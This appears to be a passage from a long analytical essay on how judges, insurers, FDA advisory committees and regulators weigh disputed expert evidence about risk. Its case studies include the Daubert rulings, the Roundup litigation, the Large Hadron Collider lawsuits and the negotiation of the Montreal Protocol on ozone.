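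The medians are harder to explain in this way. The median premium was $1,000 when the firms agreed on 1% and $1,925 when they conflicted. The expected loss was $2,000 on the more pessimistic firm's estimate, so many insurers seem to have set their price almost as if that firm were right. This may be sensible for a company that could fail if it charged too little. A regulator who did the same would give the more pessimistic side nearly all the weight without having judged its case.

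Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to charge more when advisers openly disagreed than when they agreed on a range, because disagreement suggests that one adviser is incompetent. Overall, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, though for fire risks insurers charged about 8% less when the advisers disagreed. The study therefore gives advisers little reason to hide a disagreement by presenting an agreed range.

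The insurers seemed to blame the firms for disagreeing about fires but not about hurricanes. For fire, 58% agreed that both firms had done their work very well when their exact figures matched, but only 20% did when the figures conflicted. For hurricanes, the shares were 28% and 31%. Each percentage comes from fewer than thirty answers, but Cabantous and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they expect competent firms to agree, whereas estimates of hurricane damage depend heavily on the choice of climate model.

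### Which weaknesses shrink with experience

Professionals had an advantage in tasks that they practise often and that expose their mistakes. Judges often interpret statutes, and higher courts can overturn their rulings. Insurers see each year's fire claims. In Margolis's account, professional judgment depends on this kind of feedback, because people get better at recognising what matters by reviewing their successes and failures.

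A judge who admits a flawed study seldom learns that it was flawed, and judges without scientific training were no better than mock jurors at noticing flaws. Judges split along political lines over risks as clearly as the public did, and officials' better knowledge of the facts did not bring the parties closer together. Decision-makers get no feedback on a danger that has never occurred, so years of making other decisions may increase their confidence more than their accuracy.

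The insurers had the advantage of knowing how much agreement to expect in a field. Members of a board or committee could learn this by asking how often specialists in that field agree when they work separately, before treating disagreement as a sign of incompetence. None of these studies tested whether professionals are less swayed by a confident witness than the students in the previous section were.

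### Why agreement with advisers proves little

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug, and can first ask a committee of outsiders to vote. Most members are medical or scientific experts, though some represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of its drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with a decision.

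Two bodies that usually say yes will often agree by chance. The committees supported 71% of the new drugs in the comparison and the FDA approved 78%, so they would have agreed about 62% of the time even if their answers had been unrelated. They actually agreed on new drugs 88% of the time as well, so their answers were related.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, studied 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. They found that the FDA departed from 22% of the committees' recommendations, and that when it did, it was usually stricter than the committee. The approval figures for new drugs give the opposite impression, because the agency eventually approved 97% of those a committee had supported and a third of those a committee had opposed.

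Part of the explanation is that Zhang and colleagues followed each drug for only a year after the vote. When Daval and colleagues looked at new drugs after one year, the FDA had approved 85% of those with a favourable vote and held back 88% of those with an unfavourable one. Drugs approved after an unfavourable vote waited a median of nearly two years. New evidence may have arrived in that time, in which case both the committee's vote and the FDA's later approval could have been right. In other cases the FDA plainly went against the advice. Advisers wanted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the agency approved both before the results were available.

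Daval and colleagues give three possible reasons for the high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisers. The advisers may persuade the FDA, they may correctly predict what it would do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. The advice changes the outcome only in the first case, and the voting record can't show which explanation is correct.

Even if the advisers did persuade the agency, both could have been wrong. Suppose every vote had one right answer, so that either the committee or the FDA was right in each of the 36 cases where they differed. Their average accuracy would then be 94% if both were right in the other 262 cases, and 6% if both were wrong in all of them. The rate of agreement would be 88% either way. The true accuracy is surely much closer to 94%, but the evidence for that is what we know about drug trials, not the rate of agreement.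 The two bodies also rely on many of the same trials, so a flaw in a trial could mislead both.

Later experience can correct only some of these mistakes. Doctors may discover that an approved drug is dangerous, but if the FDA refuses a drug that would have been safe, few patients ever take it and the error may never be discovered. The committee often votes on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so two members who agree on every fact may still vote differently.

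The FDA has other reasons to want its advisers' support. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after a committee had voted almost unanimously against it, and the decision damaged its reputation. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets Daval's findings as evidence that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids recalling them before a controversial reversal. The counts fit that interpretation but can't establish a motive. The agency may also hold fewer meetings because they take a lot of work to prepare, or because it has come to rely more on its own staff. It held 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

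Who sits on the panels may matter more than how often they meet. An interview in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) describes newer ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest on subjects the administration cares about. An agency that chose only advisers who already agreed with it could follow their advice every time.

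## How courts have handled disputed technical risk

American judges deal with disputed science mainly when they rule on which experts a jury may hear and when they review a regulator's decision. They don't have to say which scientists are right, but both tasks are hard to do without forming some view.

### Which experts a jury may hear

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test, which measured blood pressure. The trial judge refused to allow the testimony, and in 1923 an appeal court upheld that decision because the test had not gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Lawyers call the requirement of general acceptance the Frye test, and most American courts used it for decades.

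Under Frye, a judge has to find out whether specialists accept a method, which is easier than assessing the method herself. But this is a form of counting experts and has the weaknesses Goldman described. She has to decide whose acceptance matters, and people who make their living from a technique will usually accept it. A method can also be sound but too new for most specialists to have accepted it.

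In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers took during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies of over 130,000 patients in total, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier data. The lower courts excluded their testimony for lack of general acceptance.

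The justices ruled that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had displaced Frye. Trial judges now had to check for themselves that an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and relevant to the case. The Court suggested four factors:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether any standards control its use
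- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Error rates are useful only if somebody has measured them. A judge can look up whether a theory has been published and accepted without understanding the science, but deciding whether it is testable takes some grasp of the theory. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, said he did not know what his colleagues meant by falsifiability and doubted that judges should become amateur scientists. Most of the state judges Gatowski's team later interviewed could not explain the idea either. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology.

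When the Bendectin case returned to the appeal court in 1995, the judges again excluded the families' experts, partly because none of the statistical experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 babies have a defect without the drug and 15 do with it. The drug then causes five of the 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular child's defect is one in three. A plaintiff must show that the drug more likely than not caused the injury, so on these figures alone every family would lose. If 25 babies in every 10,000 had a defect with the drug, the chance would rise to 60% and every family could win. Even on the first set of figures, the drug might reasonably be banned by a regulator, who has to decide only whether relief from nausea justifies five extra defects in 10,000 births.

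In Daubert, the Supreme Court told judges to concentrate on an expert's methods and leave his conclusions to the jury. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), it admitted that the two are hard to separate. Robert Joiner was an electrician and smoker with lung cancer who had worked around PCBs, the chemicals in Cooper's mock trial. His experts relied partly on a study in which researchers injected infant mice with huge doses. The Court said a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Goldman thought novices were badly placed to judge the size of such a gap. The Court also told appeal judges to overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can treat the same expert differently and both be upheld.

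Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen scientific testimony to cover engineers and other experts. The witness was a tyre analyst who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court let judges use whichever Daubert factors were helpful, but said an expert must be as rigorous in court as specialists in his field are in their normal work. A judge without technical training has a better chance of applying this standard than the Daubert factors, because she can ask how the witness does the same work outside litigation.

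Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of his methods. The committee that drafted the change thought too many judges had been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough data. The amendment makes it clearer that judges must decide this, but it doesn't improve their ability to do so. New York, Illinois and some other states still use versions of the Frye test.

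### Roundup: one dispute, opposite verdicts

Juries in the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup have reached opposite verdicts on much the same scientific dispute. The plaintiffs have non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, and blame glyphosate, the product's original active ingredient. Bayer, which bought Roundup's maker Monsanto in 2018, denies that glyphosate causes cancer. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* that public bodies disagree too. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found it unlikely to cause cancer in people who use it as directed.

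The two agencies asked slightly different questions. The cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA considers the exposures people are likely to get. A juror has to decide the narrower question of whether Roundup caused this plaintiff's illness.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversaw the federal cases, let the plaintiffs' experts testify in 2018 even though he thought the evidence linking glyphosate to cancer was rather weak. When Edwin Hardeman's claim went to trial the next year, Chhabria had the jury decide what caused the cancer before it heard about Monsanto's conduct. The jurors still found for Hardeman. In a later ruling that Hans quotes, Chhabria wrote that the "metaphorical jury is still out" on glyphosate and that both sides had credible evidence.

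Only a couple of dozen of about 200,000 claims have reached a jury. Bayer has won some and lost others, including one in Georgia where the jury awarded $2.1 billion. Careful jurors could reach different verdicts if the evidence is close to even, and the plaintiffs also had different exposures and medical histories, so the split doesn't prove that any jury misunderstood the science. But a small difference in belief can greatly change the outcome, because a jury must award nothing if it is 45% sure and may award millions if it is 55% sure.

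In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed the claim that had won many of these cases. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell $1.25 million after he argued that Monsanto failed to warn him, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains. The Court ruled 7–2 against him, holding that federal pesticide law bars such a claim when the EPA has approved a label without requiring a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In a dissent quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy". The justices decided that the EPA's view on warnings prevails over a jury's, but did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

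Bayer won the next trial in October, against three women in St. Louis, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026). The women alleged design defects, negligence and fraud, so the jurors may have doubted the link with cancer or not found Bayer at fault. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion over up to 21 years, which could still be appealed. Lieb reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. The sum reflects what each side feared from more trials, and Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

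### Should the court have its own scientists?

Learned Hand, later a well-known American judge, asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between experts when they needed experts because they lacked the knowledge themselves. In *Expertise on Trial*, Dillon (2018) concludes that they can't, because only someone with expertise in a field can make a warranted judgment about a scientific fact within it. His main example is a version of Joiner's case in which two eminent toxicologists support Joiner, an electrician, while two equally eminent doctors have read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Dillon asks how a lawyer could choose between them.

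No judge could master every science that comes to court, so Dillon proposes making the court as a whole competent by creating an office of scientists within the federal judiciary. These "scientific adjuncts" would have legal authority to decide scientific questions before trial, including those about admissibility, and would testify as witnesses at trial.

Jurors may need less expertise than Dillon requires. Hans argues that they have to understand an expert only well enough to apply the testimony to the case. She cites a trade secrets trial in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but an observer, Richard Lempert, thought all but one had sensible views on the verdict. She also reports a classic study in which judges agreed with their juries' verdicts 78% of the time. This is a weaker answer to Dillon, because the judges were probably no better at science than the jurors.

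Dillon's standard may also be too high. A civil juror only has to decide which side is more likely right, and Goldman's indirect evidence, such as an expert's failure to answer an objection, can be enough for that. Dillon could reply that such evidence is weak when the experts are equally qualified and prepared, and in those trials a verdict may be little better than a guess.

Dillon's remedy would work best where one side's experts disagree with most of their field, because a toxicologist inside the court would notice. If the field itself is divided, the toxicologist will belong to one of the camps, and the choice of toxicologist may decide the case. He may also know little about the other sciences involved. Joiner's experts relied on both animal experiments and studies of exposed workers, which different specialists usually carry out. Judges can already appoint neutral experts, and they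 face the same difficulty when they do.

### Reviewing a regulator

Agencies such as the EPA already combine legal authority with scientific staff, much as Dillon wants courts to do. Some critics would leave technical risks almost entirely to these agencies. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (Gillette and Krier, 1990) summarises their argument that juries share the public's fear of new technologies, and so may penalise a vaccine or a nuclear power station but not older, more dangerous alternatives. Gillette and Krier think it premature to give agencies more power at the courts' expense, because the critics have not shown that agencies would do better.

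Judges can identify some agency mistakes without resolving the scientific dispute. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer risk. The judges could compare the EPA's reasoning with its published method without knowing whether glyphosate was dangerous. The EPA withdrew the decision but said its scientific view had not changed.

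The judges in Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976) famously disagreed about how far courts should go into the science. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The law allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and manufacturers said it had not proved that lead from car exhausts harmed anyone. The federal appeal court in Washington upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger means a risk of harm and does not require proof that harm has occurred. He added that a small chance of great harm can endanger people as much as a large chance of minor harm, which is the reasoning behind the threshold rule.

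David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted to uphold the order but disagreed about how judges should decide such cases. Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to examine scientific evidence themselves. He wanted them to make agencies disclose their evidence and answer their critics, so that scientists and the public could find the errors. Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing the substance of these decisions, and they could not abandon it. He thought they had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had acted reasonably, but should not pick the answer they preferred.

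Bazelon's approach relies on things a non-expert can check, such as whether an agency replied to an objection. But an agency can reply to every objection and still be wrong, and a judge needs to know some science to notice when a reply doesn't address the objection. Under Leventhal's approach, judges may not learn enough of the science. The Florida judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment did poorly, but they had only a short description to work from, while a judge reviewing an agency has written arguments from both sides and the agency's explanation.

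The Supreme Court ruled out the strongest version of Bazelon's approach in 1978, when it overturned one of his nuclear power decisions and barred judges from making agencies follow more elaborate procedures than the law required. Judges still check whether an agency considered the important evidence and gave a rational explanation for its choice, which is closer to what Leventhal wanted.

In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut workers' permitted exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit industry could meet. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens said the agency first had to show that the existing limit left a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion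 chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to choose a threshold between them.

He did not require certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes him as saying that the agency could use cautious assumptions and risk "error on the side of overprotection". Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that workers would stay exposed while the agency looked for figures that scientists could not yet provide. The ruling delayed the rule by seven years, but the agency made a better argument for it when it issued the same limit of one part per million in 1987, with an estimate that put the risk under the old limit well above one in a thousand.

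In Baltimore Gas (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody knew whether this was true, because no permanent storage site existed. The Court said that judges must be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The commission had helped its case by admitting the uncertainty and making pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis.

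Judges therefore defer most when the agency has the least evidence. This makes sense if the judges know even less than the agency, but it gives an agency a reason to present an ordinary judgment as frontier science.

Loper Bright (2024) ended a different kind of deference, under which judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. That rule came from a 1984 case called Chevron. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. If Ethyl were heard today, the court would decide independently whether "will endanger" covers an unproven risk. It would still defer to the EPA on whether lead in petrol posed such a risk, because Loper Bright kept deferential review for agencies' findings of fact and policy choices. Congress can also still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits.

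Some questions are both legal and scientific, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs, an example Justice Elena Kagan raised in a dissent. Judges must now answer such questions themselves, though they may consider the agency's view. Baltimore Gas remains good law, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 2025 when it told judges to defer to agencies' environmental predictions.

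### The lawsuits against the collider

No regulator had authority over the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, so courts had no regulator's decision to review. CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the collider near Geneva, belongs to a group of governments. Before the collider started in 2008, critics claimed that it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and destroy the Earth. They asked courts for orders to stop it, because suing for damages would be impossible after such a disaster.

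*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces what happened to lawsuits against an experiment at CERN. Swiss judges dismissed one because treaties protect CERN from being sued there. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. A German plaintiff wanted her government to vote against the experiment at CERN. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected her claim in 2010, saying that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not a sufficient basis for it.

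Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the United States should have prepared an environmental impact statement because it had helped to pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because American involvement was too small for the environmental law to apply. She did not ridicule the plaintiffs, and Johnson quotes her remark that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

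Physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, urged the appeal court to uphold the dismissal. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation's summary of their brief (2009), the United States provided only 10% of the funds, so withdrawing them would not stop the project. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that Wagner had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The judges reasoned that his fear was speculative, that the American government did not control CERN, and that an order against that government would not stop the collider.

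The reasons about control are sound and would have been enough. The reason about harm is less satisfactory, because the judges required a "credible threat of harm" without hearing evidence on whether the threat was credible. Under that requirement, a plaintiff who fears an unprecedented disaster must show that his fear is reasonable before he can get a trial, even though he may need the trial to show it.

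Judges can sometimes stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. Johnson's best example is a 1946 case about a Kentucky coal mine under a mountainside. A railway company said that removing the pillars of coal might bring the slope down on its trains, and equal numbers of experts agreed and disagreed. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a fatal landslide was improbable. The appeal judges reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

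Taken literally, that principle would forbid running the railway as well as the mine. The judges also knew a lot about landslides and only had to decide how likely one was to hit a train. The collider dispute, by contrast, was about whether black holes could form at all and what they would do if they did.

### Judging the experts instead of the physics

Johnson thinks a court could still examine such a claim, but would have difficulty finding a disinterested expert. By CERN's count, half the world's particle physicists do their research there, and all five members of its official safety group came from its own theory division. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, he therefore proposes that judges examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim. They would ask who had a career at stake, whether colleagues were free to disagree, and how many debatable assumptions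 the argument needed, since bias is less likely to distort a simple argument than a long one full of choices.

A judge could also have followed the history of CERN's case without understanding the equations. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that CERN's collider might. In 2003 CERN reported that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned that in 2004, and by 2008 CERN was relying on a new argument about stars. CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small.

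Johnson also proposes comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the danger from the collider "essentially nonexistent", but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. A judge could ask her why physicists should be an exception. She might have a good answer, since physicists' theories have passed far more exact tests than economists' have.

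These methods help in deciding how much weight to give an expert's assurance. If CERN's physicists would have called the collider safe whether or not it was, their assurance is no evidence that it is safe, like the agreement of Goldman's disciples, but that would not make the collider dangerous. The same tests would count against the plaintiffs, one of whom described himself as a "leading researcher in the field of Time Theory". A safety argument may change because its authors are determined to reach a particular answer, or because they take criticism seriously.

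The judge would eventually have to consider the physics, and some of it is easy to follow. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. "Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes" (2008) answered that some white dwarfs, which are very dense stars, would have trapped even the fast ones, yet old white dwarfs still exist. A judge could see that each side had answered the other, but she would need a specialist to confirm that the stars are dense enough.

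The collider has now run for more than fifteen years without causing a catastrophe. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because in one scenario in the study a black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The survival of white dwarfs is still better evidence against that scenario.

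## Ozone: regulating before the science was settled

In the 1970s and 1980s, governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable group of chemicals, before anyone could show that they had harmed people. CFCs cooled refrigerators, cleaned circuit boards and propelled deodorant from spray cans. They were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the chief American negotiator of the treaty that now controls CFCs told the US Senate that manufacturers had tested them thoroughly by the usual standards. However, nobody had considered their possible effects thirty miles above the ground.

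### Spray cans

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs do not break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, as most gases do. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

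A senior executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis of ozone depletion was "purely speculative". He was right that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the industry also argued that waiting another year for more research would do no harm. This argument was weaker, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for more than a century, so any damage from a year's delay would last for generations.

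American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, without waiting for the research. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. This wording left much less room for the argument in Ethyl over whether the law covered unproven risks. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols. The ban cost little, since people could switch to pumps, roll-ons and other propellants.

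### An estimate that kept moving

Congress and the agencies relied on the National Academy of Sciences, which estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed at about their current level.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss | American policy around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% | Ban on most aerosol uses (1978) |
| 1979 | About 16% | EPA proposal to limit other uses (1980) |
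| 1982 | 5% to 9% | No new limits |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Pressure on other countries to ban aerosols |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept improving their measurements of how fast the gases react. Based on the 1971 figure for skin cancer, the central estimates ranged from 14,000 to more than 110,000 extra cases a year. Even the lowest would probably have justified giving up most spray cans. The dispute mattered more for refrigeration and insulation, where substitutes were expensive or did not yet exist.

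In 1982, after estimates of ozone loss had fallen, members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The following year, the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, even though the estimates were still falling. By then the EPA had a new head, William Ruckelshaus, and a foreign ban would protect Americans at almost no extra cost to them.

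None of the models behind the four estimates included the reactions on cloud particles that destroy ozone over Antarctica, because nobody knew about them. The Academy's range could allow for errors in the reactions its scientists had thought of, but not for one they had missed. This is the problem Ord and colleagues described, and in this case the omission made the danger look smaller than it was.

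### From Vienna to Montreal

European governments thought the American ban expensive and premature. The British government was close to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, and CFCs were a valuable export. Benedick recalls that company executives served on European delegations and that his team came across an official European instruction typed on a French manufacturer's letterhead. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

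Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American satellites had passed over this hole in the ozone layer for years. Benedick says their computers automatically rejected readings that far below the models' predictions, although NASA scientists have said the software only flagged such readings for checking.

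Chlorine over Antarctica rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone. After that, ozone collapsed each spring. A regulator who waited for early signs of damage would have seen chlorine more than triple and concluded that it was harmless.

The most thorough review of the evidence came out in 1986. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it for more than a year under American leadership, producing nearly 1,100 pages. Its sponsors included two UN agencies, the German research ministry and the European Commission, so European governments could not easily dismiss it as American science. It concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. The Academy's figures had assumed steady emissions, but CFC production was rising again as manufacturers found new uses. At 3% growth a year, emissions would double in about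 24 years.

In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the need for international controls. The Reagan administration was still divided, with the EPA wanting deep cuts and the White House budget office sceptical. Opponents of a strong treaty suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, an idea that newspapers, scientists and members of Congress ridiculed. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the cost of controls, even using the industry's estimate of that cost. Reagan decided in favour of strong controls.

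The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987, covered five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

The negotiators had little evidence to go on. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have had a natural cause.

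While the negotiators were finishing the text, researchers flew a converted spy plane through the hole and found high levels of active chlorine where ozone had been lost. In March 1988 an international panel that had re-examined all the earlier records reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986. It also reported that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic hole. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

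### Why governments acted

Edward Parson's 2003 history of the treaty gives much of the credit to the joint assessment. Until 1986 each government could cite whichever study suited it, but afterwards they all had the same document, which their own scientists had helped to write. This fits the timing, since the United States, American industry and most of Europe all changed their positions in the following year or so. Sunstein includes the 1988 findings among the assessments that prepared the way for Montreal, but they came six months after the signing, so they can explain only what governments did later.

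The assessment did not persuade everyone. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, notes that Britain opposed controls until after the Montreal Protocol, citing scientific uncertainty. He thinks other European governments simply outmanoeuvred Britain.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and policymakers who shared a concern about CFCs. They gave governments and manufacturers information and helped them form their policies. A chart of the network's members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department. This makes Haas's explanation hard to test, since a network that includes the chief negotiator is bound to have influenced the negotiations. Haas's explanation also overlaps with Parson's,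 because the chart includes Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the joint assessment.

The network's members explained the science to people who could not follow it, but they worked too closely together to count as independent sources. The joint assessment was more useful than their agreement because it set out the evidence for others to challenge.

Benedick calls science indispensable but puts more weight than the others on how the negotiators used it. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate, so that opponents could not discredit it by exposing an overstatement. He was describing his own work, though, and by 2005 he knew that the treaty had succeeded.

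Sunstein argues that the United States supported cuts because it had far more to gain than to lose. American forecasts put the extra deaths from skin cancer at more than five million by 2165 if nobody acted, and the country would have come out ahead even if it had made the cuts alone. Britain, which had more to lose, resisted.

Grundmann replies that cost-benefit analysis did not play a decisive role. In his account, officials at the EPA, NASA and the State Department worked with scientists and UN staff to get an ambitious treaty despite long resistance from the White House. They were also lucky that American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face similar rules, and that the Greens had entered the German parliament.

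Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's book about the negotiations. Sunstein quotes its description of the economists' study as a "major break", while Grundmann cites its chapter on how officials overcame the White House. The two accounts are compatible, because the study may have settled an argument that would have ended much earlier if those officials had given up. The study also depended on the science, since the economists needed a forecast of ozone loss to estimate future deaths.

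Companies had their own reasons to change sides. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, objects to the view that governments simply pushed industry into innovating, because the problem needed a technological solution and companies controlled the technology. DuPont accepted an international freeze in 1986, apparently after making progress on substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable by then, and a treaty would create a market for their replacements. Sunstein says the reasons for DuPont's shift remain unclear.

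Comparing countries gives some support to the economic explanation. British and American officials could read the same assessment, but they disagreed about what to do, roughly in line with their industries' interests. Costs alone explain less well why the American government wanted only an aerosol ban in 1983 but deep cuts in every use three years later. The assessment, the discovery of the ozone hole and the progress on substitutes all came between those dates, and nobody can separate their effects with only one treaty to study.

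The influence of the Antarctic ozone hole is especially hard to judge. Sunstein thinks it transformed the politics, while Benedick stresses that scientists could not yet explain it. Both can be right, because satellite pictures of the hole could frighten a senator even if a careful negotiator would not cite them.

### Starting small

The 1987 treaty was much too weak. CFCs last so long that the amount in the air would have kept rising even with emissions halved. The EPA calculated that holding it steady would take a cut of about 85%. The 1988 findings meant that an even larger cut was needed, because steady levels would have left the Antarctic hole permanent. For the hole to close, chlorine had to fall from 3 parts per billion to 2.

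The negotiators had prepared for this by requiring governments to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels. If the evidence justifies it, member countries can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The change binds all of them without each having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

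This made agreement easier in 1987. Governments that doubted the science could accept a 50% cut because the case for going further would depend on new evidence, while those already worried could accept it because tightening it later would not require a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to more than ninety.

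IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* lists three panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The third matters because a government deciding how fast to phase out a chemical also needs to know what could replace it. Many people check the science panel's work. For NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), 123 scientists reviewed the second draft by post, and 80 people then met in Switzerland to discuss the authors' responses and write the summary.

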